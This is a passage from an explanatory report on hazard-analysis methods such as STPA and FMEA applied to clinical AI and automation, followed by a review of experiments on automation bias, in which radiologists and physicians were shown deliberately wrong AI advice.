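Hagiwara and colleagues could reply that they drew the system's boundary around the clinician and the software, and that over-reliance is a state of that pair. This is partly right, because the same degree of trust can be excessive with a poor model and sensible with a good one. But "too heavily" doesn't specify when the pair is in that state. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to use the word "unsafe" when describing hazards for a similar reason, because the hazard is supposed to define what unsafe means.

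The problem also affects the *system-level constraints*, which an analyst obtains by inverting the hazards. If the hazard is that aircraft fly too close together, the constraint is that they must keep a minimum separation. Air traffic controllers can measure the separation and order a pilot to turn. Inverting the first hazard listed above gives "Clinician must not rely too heavily on CADx system", where CADx means computer-aided diagnosis.

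To enforce that constraint, someone would have to notice over-reliance and be able to stop it. The clinic couldn't detect it from the record of a single case, because a dermatologist who agrees with the AI after a careful look may leave the same entry as one who agrees without looking. Over many cases, the clinic could count how often its dermatologists accept the AI's errors, if it later learns which results were wrong. The constraint is therefore a reasonable aim but can't be enforced as a rule. If a clinic treated it as a rule, dermatologists would become moral crumple zones, like the nurse who checks a chatbot, because they would be responsible for their own automation bias while the conditions that encourage it stayed the same. Hagiwara and colleagues do turn the constraint into interface features in their later steps.

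Inverting the better-formed hazard gives a constraint that no clinic could fully meet either, because some melanomas look like harmless moles. For such cases, the Handbook has a second form of constraint, which states what must happen if the hazard occurs. Here, the constraint would be that if a melanoma is on file as benign, the clinic must find the error and recall the patient before the cancer spreads. This leaves the means open so that designers can choose, for example, a second reader or a repeat photograph after three months.

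### Step 2: the control structure

The control structure is a diagram with each controller above whatever it controls. Downward arrows are commands, and upward arrows are feedback. An arrow shows only that a channel exists. Leveson and Thomas stress that a command might not be followed, and that feedback might not arrive or might be inaccurate.

The diagram by Hagiwara and colleagues centres on the clinician, the diagnostic software and its explanation module. They define five control actions:

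1. The software provides a diagnosis.
2. The clinician requests clarification.
3. The explanation module provides relevant explanations.
4. The clinician verifies the diagnosis.
5. The clinician makes the final decision, using the output and personal expertise.

Strictly speaking, the software's diagnosis is feedback rather than a control action, because the software has no authority over the clinician. Leveson and Thomas say that confusing the two rarely changes the outcome, since the fourth step also examines missing and incorrect feedback.

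To decide what feedback a controller needs, the analyst asks what the controller must know to do the job. A dermatologist deciding whether to accept "benign" needs to know whether the mole shows signs of melanoma and how far to trust the AI on a mole like this one. The photograph helps the dermatologist look for those signs. The results of past cases would help the dermatologist judge how far to trust the AI, but the clinic has few of them because it has little reason to remove and test a mole it has recorded as benign. The analyst has found this gap in the feedback just by drawing the diagram, which Leveson and Thomas say is sometimes possible.

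The published diagram also shows nobody above the clinician. Harrington observes that when hazard analyses include people at all, they often include only the operators and not the managers. In the skin clinic, the department decides how many patients are on each list and what a dermatologist must do to overrule the AI. Once the analyst adds the department as a controller, the diagram shows where a cause such as time pressure comes from, and the analyst can address a requirement to the people who create that pressure.

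### Step 3: unsafe control actions

An *unsafe control action* is a command or decision that leads to a hazard in a particular context. The analyst takes each control action in turn and applies four guide phrases to it. For the dermatologist, they could produce these entries:

| Guide phrase | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The dermatologist records no diagnosis when the mole is a melanoma and the patient needs a referral. |
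| Provided | The dermatologist records "benign" when the mole is a melanoma. |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The dermatologist confirms the AI's "benign" before examining the photograph, when the mole is a melanoma. |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The dermatologist stops examining the photograph after checking the area the AI highlighted, when the signs of melanoma are elsewhere. |

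The last entry concerns verification, which takes time. Recording a diagnosis happens in an instant, so the phrase does not apply to it.

A full entry has five parts: who acts, which of the four types it is, the action, the context and a link to a hazard. The context matters most, because confirming "benign" is correct when the mole is harmless. It must describe actual conditions, such as "when the mole is a melanoma". "When the dermatologist wrongly thinks the mole is harmless" describes a mistaken belief, which is a cause and belongs in the fourth step. The analyst keeps the entry even if the clinic has a second reader, since STPA is a worst-case method and the second reader may also miss the melanoma.

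Hagiwara and colleagues identified 12 unsafe control actions. In one, the software gives an incorrect or misleading result. In another, it gives an incomplete or unclear explanation. Three concern the clinician, who may fail to review the output adequately, accept it without considering alternatives, or disregard the AI's recommendations entirely.

Leveson and Thomas describe the four types as provably complete, meaning that every unsafe control action falls under one of them, but analysts still have to supply the contexts. Five control actions and four types make 20 combinations, some of which do not apply, while others yield several entries. Another team could therefore apply the method correctly to the same software and list more or fewer than 12 entries.

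Inverting an unsafe control action gives a *controller constraint*. The third entry in the table becomes "the dermatologist must examine the photograph before confirming the AI's result". This is more useful than a rule against relying too heavily on the AI, because it specifies an action and its place in a sequence, and software can enforce the sequence.

### Step 4: from one unsafe control action to two requirements

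The tenth unsafe control action on the published list is that the clinician does not adequately review or verify the output. One version an observer could recognise is the clinician confirming the result before examining the photograph. A *loss scenario* explains why a competent person would do that.

The analyst starts with the dermatologist's process model, which includes the beliefs that the mole is harmless and that the AI hardly ever gets such moles wrong. The first belief came from the label, which appeared before the photograph, and the second came from months without a visible error. Harrington draws ready-made scenarios from human factors research. In one that closely fits this case, a controller responsible for verifying information rarely encounters errors and so skips the check to save time.

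Next, the analyst asks why the feedback did not correct these beliefs. The screen showed high confidence, but that figure was the model's own estimate and had not been checked against the correct diagnosis. The explanation highlighted the mole, which looked reasonable, but a model can use the right part of the image and still reach the wrong conclusion. According to the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI safety scenario interpretation of medical images* (2025), limited transparency can make it hard for clinicians to understand how such a tool reached its result. Nothing on the screen indicated that the model performs poorly on this type of mole. If the dermatologist had confirmed a wrong "benign" result before, nobody had reported the error back.

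Workload is another factor. Suppose the department has put 40 patients on the list because the AI makes reading faster, and disagreeing with the AI takes longer than the one click needed to agree. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes the reverse case, in which an AI flags a thyroid nodule as highly suspicious but the clinician judges it to be a benign cyst. To overrule the AI, the clinician has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and the patient may come to harm if the AI was right.

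In the complete scenario, the mole is an early melanoma, and the AI labels it benign with high confidence. The dermatologist is running late with a list of 40 patients, sees the label first and has not noticed an error by the AI in months. The interface gives no warning about this type of mole and allows confirmation with one click. The dermatologist confirms the result before examining the photograph, and the patient goes home with a benign diagnosis on file.

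Leveson and Thomas insist on whole scenarios because a list of separate factors doesn't show how they combine. A dermatologist with time to spare might have examined the photograph despite the label, and a hurried one might have examined it if the label had not yet appeared. Each possibility suggests a requirement.

The interface must withhold the AI's result until the dermatologist has opened the photograph and recorded a provisional diagnosis. This requirement is an example of *cognitive forcing*, which means making people think before they accept advice. A tester can check the requirement by trying to reach the result some other way. Passing the test would show only that the interface enforces the order, because a hurried dermatologist could still enter "benign" for every mole and then accept whatever the AI suggests.

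The requirement on the organisation is that the department must not schedule more patients in a session than its dermatologists can assess without the AI. An auditor can check this by comparing the schedule with timed sessions. The requirement prevents managers from relying on time savings that may come from skipped reviews. However, a clinic that bought the AI to shorten its waiting list would lose that benefit, and delay can harm patients too. STPA reveals this conflict but does not provide probabilities for resolving it.

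Analysts following the Handbook also look for ways a correct decision might not be carried out. For example, the dermatologist might record "melanoma" while the records system keeps the AI's "benign" as the default, or the referral might arrive without anyone booking the operation. Hagiwara and colleagues left the delivery of treatment out of their analysis, so it would not cover the missed operation.

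### The published scenarios and guidelines

Hagiwara and colleagues built 22 loss scenarios and sorted their causes into four areas: limits of the algorithm, limits of system resources, gaps in the interface, and clinicians' trust. They pursued the interface and trust, and derived six design guidelines. They also built a prototype interface and recorded which unsafe control actions each guideline addresses:

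| Guideline | Unsafe control actions | Features in the prototype |
|---|---|---|
| G1: make explanations clear | 7, 8, 9 | Structured panels, simpler images, written summaries |
| G2: show the software's status and reliability | 2, 3, 4 | Status indicators, confidence score |
| G3: explain on request | 5, 6 | Explanation buttons, queries |
| G4: promote calibrated trust and reflection | 10, 11, 12 | Reflection prompts, reminders to verify |
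| G5: keep explanations consistent | 8 | Agreement score |
| G6: limit mental load | 6, 10 | Clean layout, details on request, patient information |

The links are explicit, so a reader can check them and see that no guideline addresses the first unsafe control action. The prototype addresses the tenth, inadequate review by the clinician, with prompts, reminders and a tidier screen. These are weaker than a rule about order, because a busy clinician can dismiss a reminder. None of the six guidelines limits the number of patients, as might be expected, since the diagram includes nobody who sets that number.

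A large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, writes the prototype's summaries. Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may rely on a summary without looking at the explanations beneath it, so the remedy creates another opportunity for automation bias. Because the Handbook's procedure is iterative, the analyst would add the summary to the control structure and examine what happens when it is wrong.

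Hagiwara and colleagues accept that no hazard analysis can guarantee completeness, yet the same sentence claims that their scenarios "cover the full space of human-AI interaction failures" relevant to the workflow. That claim is too strong, because their diagram stops at the clinician. Coverage also depends on who takes part in the analysis. Leveson and Thomas recommend a small team with different kinds of expertise. Medical physicists and radiation therapists from the hospital's own department took part in *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* (2026), which concerns a radiotherapy machine that adapts during treatment. Hagiwara and colleagues, who work at engineering institutes, mention no clinician taking part in their analysis. A working dermatologist might have pointed out, for instance, that colleagues read the AI's labels in the patient list before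 they open any photograph.

### What FMEA would record

Failure Modes and Effects Analysis (FMEA) is an older method that starts from the parts of a system. The analyst lists how each part can fail, what effect the failure would have, which barriers exist, and how probable and severe it is. Harrington reports that the main accreditor of American hospitals and the FDA both recommend it for medical devices. A version for human work treats each step of a task as a part and each human error as a failure. For the skin clinic, the worksheet might contain these two rows, each with scores for probability and severity:

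| Part or step | Failure | Cause | Effect | Existing barrier | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | Labels a melanoma benign | Too few similar training images | Dermatologist receives wrong advice | Dermatologist reviews the photograph | Retrain the model |
| Dermatologist's review | Does not check the AI's result | Inattention | Melanoma on file as benign | Training | Add a reminder |

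Both rows are correct, and both remedies might help. But the first row counts the dermatologist as a barrier against the AI's error, while the AI's label is part of the reason the dermatologist does not look. Neither row includes that connection. An analyst who multiplied the two probabilities would be treating the failures as independent, the same mistake that the Swiss cheese picture makes easy. The screen that shows the label first has no row because it works as designed, and the list of 40 patients has none because a schedule is not a part that can break.

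An experienced FMEA team could still write "saw the AI's label first" in the causes column, but the method doesn't prompt them to look for it. FMEA also has strengths that STPA lacks. Harrington calls it excellent for finding single parts whose failure would bring down a whole system, and managers can use its scores to decide what to fix first. The worksheet may be all a clinic needs for failures like a cracked lens or a server losing power.

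### The test of agreement between explanations

Hagiwara and colleagues did collect data for their fifth guideline, which concerns consistency. They reasoned that if two methods for explaining a model's result give different explanations, the clinician should be wary of that result. They tested how often this happens by running 40 images of melanomas and harmless moles through AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012.

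They first compared two methods, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, that map which areas of an image most influenced the result. They measured agreement by dividing the area that both maps highlight by the area that at least one of them highlights. If each map highlighted 100 pixels and they shared 23, the union would be 177 pixels and the score 23/177, or 0.13. The mean score across the 40 images was also 0.13, so the two maps mostly highlighted different areas, which a dermatologist who saw only one map could not know.

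They also compared two methods, TCAV and SHAP, that score how much different human-recognisable concepts contributed to the result. They measured agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of scores are in the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated. The mean was 0.70, though some images scored below 0.50. Two methods with a similarity of about 0.70 can still disagree about which concept mattered more. For example, if one method gives two concepts scores of 3 and 1 and the other gives them 1 and 2, the cosine similarity is 5/√50, or about 0.71.

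The two means are on different scales, so they do not show that concept explanations are five times as consistent as image maps. There is no baseline for chance either. Two maps that each highlighted a random 23% of an image would also score about 0.13.

The threshold for a warning is a more practical problem. Hagiwara and colleagues classify agreement of 0.4 or less as low, and propose that low agreement should trigger warnings or prompts. But the image-map scores had a mean of 0.13 and a variance of only 0.01, so at least about seven images in eight must have scored 0.4 or less and would trigger the warning. In their own example, the software confidently classifies an unusual mole as melanoma, and an agreement score of 0.363, which they call relatively low, prompts the clinician to look again. That score is nearly three times the mean for image maps. Clinicians who saw the warning on almost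 every image would probably learn to ignore it, as people do with other frequent false alarms.

A useful warning would also have to appear more often when the diagnosis is wrong. Hagiwara and colleagues inspected the images with low agreement and found that many had ambiguous or complex patterns, but they do not report whether AlexNet made more errors on these images. They acknowledge that two methods can agree while reflecting the same faulty reasoning, and that disagreement does not always mean the diagnosis is wrong.

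No clinician took part in the test. It measured how explanation methods behave on one old network and does not show that the prototype makes anyone safer. Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge this and plan studies with users. Those studies would need to include images that the model gets wrong and count how many of those errors clinicians catch with and without the agreement score.

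## What published hazard analyses found, and how far to trust them

The software in the skin clinic only gave advice, but engineers have also published hazard analyses of machines that hold patients still, steer radiation and raise drug alerts. Three recent analyses describe how patients could be harmed even when the equipment works as its designers intended.

### A robot, a radiotherapy machine and a health record

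Radiographers cannot hold a patient in position during a mammogram, because the X-rays would expose them to too much radiation. Women who lack the strength to hold the position themselves may therefore miss screening. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) analyses MammoBot, a prototype with two robotic arms that support the patient. Radiographers, roboticists, computer scientists and legal experts took part, and a spinal injuries charity advised on the workflow.

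They began with SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), which adapts HAZOP to computer systems. HAZOP, the method the first team used at the fertiliser plant, dates from the 1960s and prompts engineers with guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse". SHARD has five guide words: omission, commission (something happens when it should not), early, late and value (a wrong figure or setting). The team applied them to each action and decision in a screening session and listed 77 deviations. They then used STPA to examine what radiographers and patients might do, and listed 35 unsafe actions and seven common errors, such as trusting the automation too much.

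One hazard is that the radiographer triggers the X-ray before the patient and the arms are still. The image may be unusable, and the patient then needs a second dose of radiation. This can happen without any part breaking, because a radiographer in a hurry may think the patient has settled when she is still shifting her weight. The revised design locks the X-ray until the patient's posture is stable, the arms have stopped, the patient has agreed and the radiographer has confirmed, all at the same time.

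The lock could worsen another hazard in the SHARD table, an X-ray taken too late, when the patient has tired and begun to move. Each extra confirmation makes her hold the position for longer. The team has not yet tested the revised workflow with patients.

The Radixact is a radiotherapy machine whose Synchrony system follows a tumour as the patient breathes. Synchrony typically takes an X-ray image every three to six seconds and adjusts the beam during treatment. Four medical physicists with experience of hazard analysis studied the system for *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, working mainly with two physicists and two radiation therapists at a hospital that had recently installed two of these machines. They modelled a control structure with 12 sub-systems and 21 control actions, and derived 108 unsafe control actions and 595 loss scenarios from it.

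In one unsafe control action, the therapist starts treatment without entering tracking settings for that patient. The therapist may believe that the default settings suit everyone, or a colleague may have worked out better ones and recorded them in the wrong place. The machine may then interrupt the beam too often, or let the tumour move too far before interrupting it. The hospital planned to test how much the settings affect tracking and to write guidance for the therapists.

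In *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report*, Thomas, Kim and colleagues (2025) applied STPA to the electronic health record of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Three or four people manage the record's roughly 4,000 rules for raising alerts, for example when two drugs interact. The team, from MIT and a consultancy, interviewed experts, listed about 120 unsafe control actions and developed 13 into scenarios.

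In one scenario, a patient mentions a medicine that another doctor prescribed, and the clinician types it into the record as free text. The rules may not recognise a drug entered this way, so a later prescription that interacts with it may raise no alert, and nothing warns the clinician that the check may have missed it. A clinician who takes the absence of an alert to mean that the drugs are safe together makes an error of omission, as the radiologist did with the unmarked mammogram.

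Thomas and colleagues also describe a rule that causes trouble even when it works as intended. It copies a patient's latest weight into the figure used for calculating doses. Staff on hospital wards value it because doctors there often forget to enter the weight. But cancer specialists need that figure to stay fixed during chemotherapy, so a new weight recorded during a routine visit to another clinic can make their treatment plan inaccurate.

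| System | Method | What the team listed | Learned component |
|---|---|---|---|
| MammoBot | SHARD, then STPA | 77 deviations, 35 unsafe human actions, 7 common errors | None named |
| Radixact Synchrony | STPA | 108 unsafe control actions, 595 scenarios | Vendor's algorithms left as a black box |
| Veterans Affairs record | STPA | About 120 unsafe control actions, 13 of them developed into scenarios | None (people wrote the rules) |

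None of these teams examined the inside of a learned model. Stefanakos and colleagues call MammoBot "embodied AI" but name no trained model, although the robot's voice commands require speech recognition, which engineers now usually build with one. The three analyses are therefore evidence about people working with automation in general. They apply to AI when the hazard comes from timing, settings or a misleading silence, which do not depend on how the software was made. They provide much less evidence about the unforeseeable errors of learned components.

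### Different methods on the same system

MammoBot's final specification has 27 requirements, 19 revised and eight new, and the team recorded which method led to each change. SHARD alone accounts for 13, STPA alone for seven, and both together for the other seven. For example, SHARD alone led to the requirement that a request to stop must work whatever state the operator's screen is in, and STPA alone led to the requirement that the robot must show whether it or the radiographer decides when to move to the next stage.

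The same team used SHARD first and then deliberately left technical faults out of the STPA, so these counts do not show that SHARD is the better method. The entries are more informative than the totals. Both tables include the early X-ray, but the SHARD table lists the cause as a failed interlock or bypassed logic, while the STPA table lists it as a rushed workflow.

The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* project applied three other methods to an AI-based infusion pump for intensive care. The project's work also led to CIEHF's white paper.

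FRAM (the Functional Resonance Analysis Method) describes everyday work as a set of linked functions, each with inputs, outputs, preconditions, resources, controls and timing. The analyst looks for ways that ordinary variations in several functions could combine to cause harm. The project's FRAM study is titled "Muddling through in the intensive care unit".

In SHERPA (the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach), analysts divide a task into steps and match each step with possible errors from a fixed list, such as "mistimed" or "wrong object". They then rate how likely and serious each error is and suggest how to prevent it. For *Predicting dispensing errors in community pharmacies*, seven people did this in three focus groups lasting 57 to 85 minutes each. *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements*, a FRAM study from a veterinary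 hospital, reports that giving a drug can involve 80 to 200 steps. A SHERPA table for an intensive care pump could therefore be much longer than the pharmacy one.

In an NHS-style hazard analysis, a team logs each hazard with its causes, effects and existing controls. The team rates each hazard's severity and likelihood, and adds controls until it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

These methods lead analysts to look at different things. In an invented case, a pump adjusts a blood pressure drug by itself, and a nurse changes the syringe when it runs low. An analyst using SHERPA goes through the syringe change and asks whether the nurse could pick up the wrong drug. An analyst using FRAM might notice that nurses prepare syringes early on busy nights, that the pump uses the drug faster when a patient gets worse, and that the syringe then runs out during a shift handover. The NHS-style log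 would contain "patient receives too much drug", with a rating and a decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

An analyst using STPA would also consider timing. *Transport physics‐informed reinforcement learning agents deployed in standalone infusion pumps* explains that drugs sharing a line can reach the patient after unpredictable delays. If the pump raises the rate and blood pressure doesn't change, it may raise the rate again while the first increase is still in the tubing. An experienced analyst could find this hazard with any of the four methods, but one of STPA's guide phrases specifically covers actions that come too early.

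### Attempts to repair STPA

STPA requires analysts to consider what a person believes and why, but many engineers have no training in this. Harrington argues that analysts without expertise in human factors may miss critical interactions, and offers a process that gives them the relevant concepts as they write loss scenarios. The thesis demonstrates the process on laboratory tests that Americans can buy without a prescription. A case study can show that the process is workable, but to show that it makes non-experts better at finding hazards, researchers would need to have two groups analyze the same system, one with the process and one without, and compare the hazards they found.

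Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapt STPA to learned components and call the result PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). They developed it on three cases. The first is a linear regression model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The second uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own actions, to set insulin doses without a person in the loop. The third is a group of image generators that artists use to plan videos.

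PHASE keeps the four steps but changes what analysts look for. Losses can include privacy or creativity as well as injury. The boundary includes the model's development, because developers choose the training data but do not directly control what the model learns from it. A component's place in the control structure can also change. The sepsis warning is advice if doctors may ignore it, but a controller if the hospital requires them to follow it. In the last step, analysts consider what happens when retraining or wider use changes what a model can do and the safeguards do not keep up.

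The Veterans Affairs analysis found something similar to this last kind of scenario in rules that people had written, although Rismani and colleagues call such scenarios unique to AI. Changes to the names and codes in the record had stopped some of the vendor's rules from working, which led to near misses. The insulin software is a better example of a new problem, because software that keeps learning during treatment can change its behaviour without anyone issuing an update.

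PHASE also doesn't prevent the mistake that Hagiwara and colleagues made in listing their hazards. One hazard in the sepsis case, "Clinician misdiagnoses the patient", is a decision by one controller and leaves out, for example, a correct diagnosis that arrives too late.

### How far to trust the results

Hazard analyses do not show how often an accident will happen, and the number of entries does not indicate how dangerous a system is. The Radixact team listed about five unsafe control actions for each control action in a radiotherapy machine, while Hagiwara and colleagues listed 2.4 for diagnostic software, but this does not mean the machine is twice as dangerous. *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy* warns against comparing such studies directly, since each depends on how the analysts drew the control structure.

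The choice of which scenarios to pursue also depends on people's judgment. The hospital staff rated the 595 Radixact scenarios by how interesting they were. A scenario counted as interesting if existing checks did not cover it, if it was new or specific to Synchrony, or if it was hard to prevent. The team pursued the top 61 and classed 440 as uninteresting. Many of the 440 deserved that rating, because the analysts had deliberately ignored the hospital's existing safeguards when writing the scenarios. But the method relies on staff knowing which safeguards work. For example, the Therac-25 operator had learned that an overdose was virtually impossible, and might well have rated an overdose scenario as uninteresting.

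Severity ratings vary in the same way. The MammoBot tables list a radiographer's over-reliance on automation as a high hazard when it allows unsafe contact forces. They list automation bias as a medium hazard when it leads the radiographer to miss unsafe motion, although a moving arm that nobody is watching could also press too hard on the patient.

No team can prove that its list is complete. Thomas and colleagues say theirs is not, and the Radixact team accepts that it may have overlooked scenarios. Rismani and colleagues suggest that several analysts with different backgrounds compare their lists, though in their own case studies the lead author did the analysis and the others reviewed it.

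Two independent lists would also allow a rough estimate of what both teams missed. Suppose one team finds 60 hazards, another finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's hazards. If its 50 hazards are also half of all hazards, the total is 100. Together the teams have listed 80, so about 20 remain. More than 20 probably remain, because teams with similar training tend to miss the same hazards, which makes their lists overlap more than they would by chance.

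None of the three healthcare analyses compares its predictions with later accidents, which would be the most direct test. MammoBot is not yet in clinical use. The Veterans Affairs scenarios came partly from interviews with people who already knew the system's problems, so they partly describe existing problems. Even a long follow-up would be hard to interpret, because a hospital that acts on a correct warning prevents the accident that would have confirmed it. The blind trial at the fertiliser plant avoided this difficulty, and researchers could repeat its design with old hospital incidents.

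Defenders of STPA reply that an unknown probability is no reason to leave a hazard in a design. In *STPA Primer*, Leveson (2013) describes the aim of hazard analysis as finding scenarios so that they can be eliminated or controlled, which does not require a probability estimate. The Therac-25's manufacturer had such an estimate, but it was worthless. The argument is convincing when a remedy is cheap and creates no new hazard. For example, a hospital can give therapists one agreed place to record tracking settings without knowing how often the settings are lost.

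It is less convincing when there isn't enough time or money for every remedy. STPA assumes that every scenario needs a remedy, yet the Radixact team set aside 534 because there were too many to pursue. The team estimates that even experienced analysts would need 200 to 250 hours for a study of this size. Three or four people maintaining 4,000 alert rules also have to decide what to fix first, which requires at least a rough idea of how often each problem occurs.

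One remedy can also work against another, as the lock on the mammography robot does. To decide how long the robot should wait before allowing an X-ray, its designers have to measure how long patients take to settle and how soon they tire.

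## Experiments on whether people catch an AI's errors

Hazard analysts can list over-reliance on automation as a possible failure, and experimenters can test for it by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how many follow it. If the experimenters randomly assign who receives the wrong advice, a clear difference between the groups' answers must come from the advice. Experiments are therefore the best evidence that an AI's output can cause human mistakes. However, they are poor evidence of how many mistakes occur in a hospital, because researchers make their AI err far more often than a hospital would accept. They do this because, at a realistic error rate, each participant might have to read thousands of images to see enough errors for a useful count.

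### Wrong suggestions in mammography

Later researchers often start from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. In their experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a category for each image, but the researchers had written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build up trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, gives the results:

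| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got more than half of these images wrong. The drop includes more than the harm from wrong suggestions, because right suggestions probably raised the figures in the middle column. The radiologists never rated the images without a suggestion, so the two effects can't be separated. Sánchez also notes that the readings had no consequences for patients and that the AI's error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use. The experiment therefore seems to show that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect is in routine screening.

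The radiologists might have deferred to wrong advice from a person too. Sánchez cites another experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under either label. Replacing a hospital's AI with a colleague's opinion would therefore not necessarily solve the problem.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) added the missing comparison with unaided reading and used a real commercial AI. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI while a device tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, they read the same cases with the AI. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy women whose images it wrongly marked.

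On the cancers that the AI missed, the experienced readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, an error of omission like the one in the invented breast clinic. Their eyes also settled on these images slightly less often, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers took 34 seconds on cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds on cases with none.

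By contrast, specificity rose from 21% to 39% on the healthy women whom the AI wrongly marked, so readers made better decisions where the AI gave false alarms. The marks may have helped readers find the area to check, which they could then dismiss. Readers may also have become less willing to recall anyone by the second round, which would reduce both false alarms and cancers found. A group that read the images twice without AI would have helped to separate these explanations. The fall in sensitivity is still large, but the experiment cannot show how much of it came from the missing marks.

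Dratsch's finding on experience also needs qualifying. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI's estimate of the risk of cancer. Half of the estimates the residents saw were wrong. Residents in their first three years recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Residents in their fourth and fifth years, who had all completed a breast imaging rotation, did almost as well when the estimate was wrong (89.3%) as when it was right (90.7%).

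These residents may have resisted when Dratsch's very experienced radiologists did not because the errors were easier to spot. The cases were written reports, so nobody had to find anything in an image, and the wrong estimates were 33 to 80 percentage points from the right ones. A low risk estimate beside a description of a plainly malignant lump is an obvious contradiction. The advanced residents noticed it, and their median confidence in the AI's estimate dropped from 5 to 1 on a five-point scale. Among the early residents, it dropped only from 4 to 3.

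Noticing a problem did not always lead to the right action. When residents categorized a lesion correctly despite the AI's wrong estimate, they still chose the treatment plan that matched the AI's error 19.4% of the time. An interface that records only the category would miss these mistakes.

### An AI that gets worse during the experiment

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) examined whether physicians would notice a system breaking down, whereas the mammography researchers studied responses to individual wrong suggestions. The 48 participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal, with an AI's recommendation and a graph of the sound to help them. They were all told that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

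The researchers had in fact edited the AI's recommendations so that it was right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block they also paired each sound with the graph of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was broken.

Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half had to classify the sound and rate their confidence first, and could then revise their answer after seeing the recommendation. Requiring an answer first is the cognitive forcing rule that the STPA example proposed for the skin clinic. It also let the researchers measure how well that group did unaided.

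Accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. The participants were not simply copying the AI, since that would have scored zero in the last block. But in each of the last three blocks they were less accurate than the second group, which worked without the AI and whose accuracy did not decline significantly.

The first block was disappointing because the AI alone was right 90% of the time and the participants lowered this to 81.45%. According to the formula for a person checking an AI, they must have overridden about 10% of its correct answers if they caught none of its errors, and about 21% if they caught them all.

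Schlicker and colleagues suggest two possible standards for successful oversight. The person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Their participants failed the first standard when the AI was good and the second when it was bad. A hospital cannot judge whether its own oversight works until it chooses between these standards.

Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) reported unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed.

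This is less surprising given how often a physician and the AI would disagree anyway. Suppose a physician judges about 75% of sounds correctly unaided, and makes errors independently of the AI. When the AI is 90% accurate, the two will disagree on about three sounds in ten. At 60% they will disagree on four or five, and at 50% on five. The trials included no feedback on the right answer, so disagreement was the main sign that the AI was making errors, and a rise from three to five in ten is hard to distinguish from a run of difficult sounds.

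The physician also has a reason to defer to the AI. If it really were 96% accurate, it would be right in eight out of every nine disagreements, so deferring would be sensible until the physician had grounds to doubt the advertised figure. Schlicker and colleagues found some support for this account. In the group that classified first, confidence in the unaided answers fell during the experiment, although the answers did not get significantly worse. The researchers tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led physicians to question their own judgment before they questioned the AI.

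Classifying first did not help. In the last block, participants who classified first scored 52.08%, about chance, while those who saw the recommendation first scored 64.58%. Results varied widely between people, and a rough 95% interval for the effect of classifying first in that block runs from 27 points worse to 2 points better. This is weak evidence that classifying first did harm, but good evidence against a large benefit under these conditions.

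Other researchers have found the expected effect of order. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, reports that physicians deferred more to a language model when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. The two findings are compatible because recording an answer first prevents the AI from shaping that answer but does not stop the person from abandoning it a few seconds later.

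The experiment has several limitations. Eighteen of the 48 participants were final-year medical students, although experience did not affect the results. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed to the decline. Each block also had its own fixed set of ten recordings, and the last ten might have been harder, although the researchers had tested the recordings beforehand to make the blocks similar. Unaided accuracy stayed steady, which counts against both explanations.

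Schlicker and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of the mismatched graphs from that of the wrong advice. But the group that classified first saw the same graphs while working unaided, and its accuracy held up, so the advice probably caused most of the harm. The experiment differs more from practice in how quickly the AI's accuracy collapsed. A fall from 90% to zero within 40 cases should be easier to notice than the slow decline of a model whose patients or scanners are changing. However, a physician in a clinic would have months to compare notes with colleagues and could examine the patient.

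### Physicians trained to question a language model

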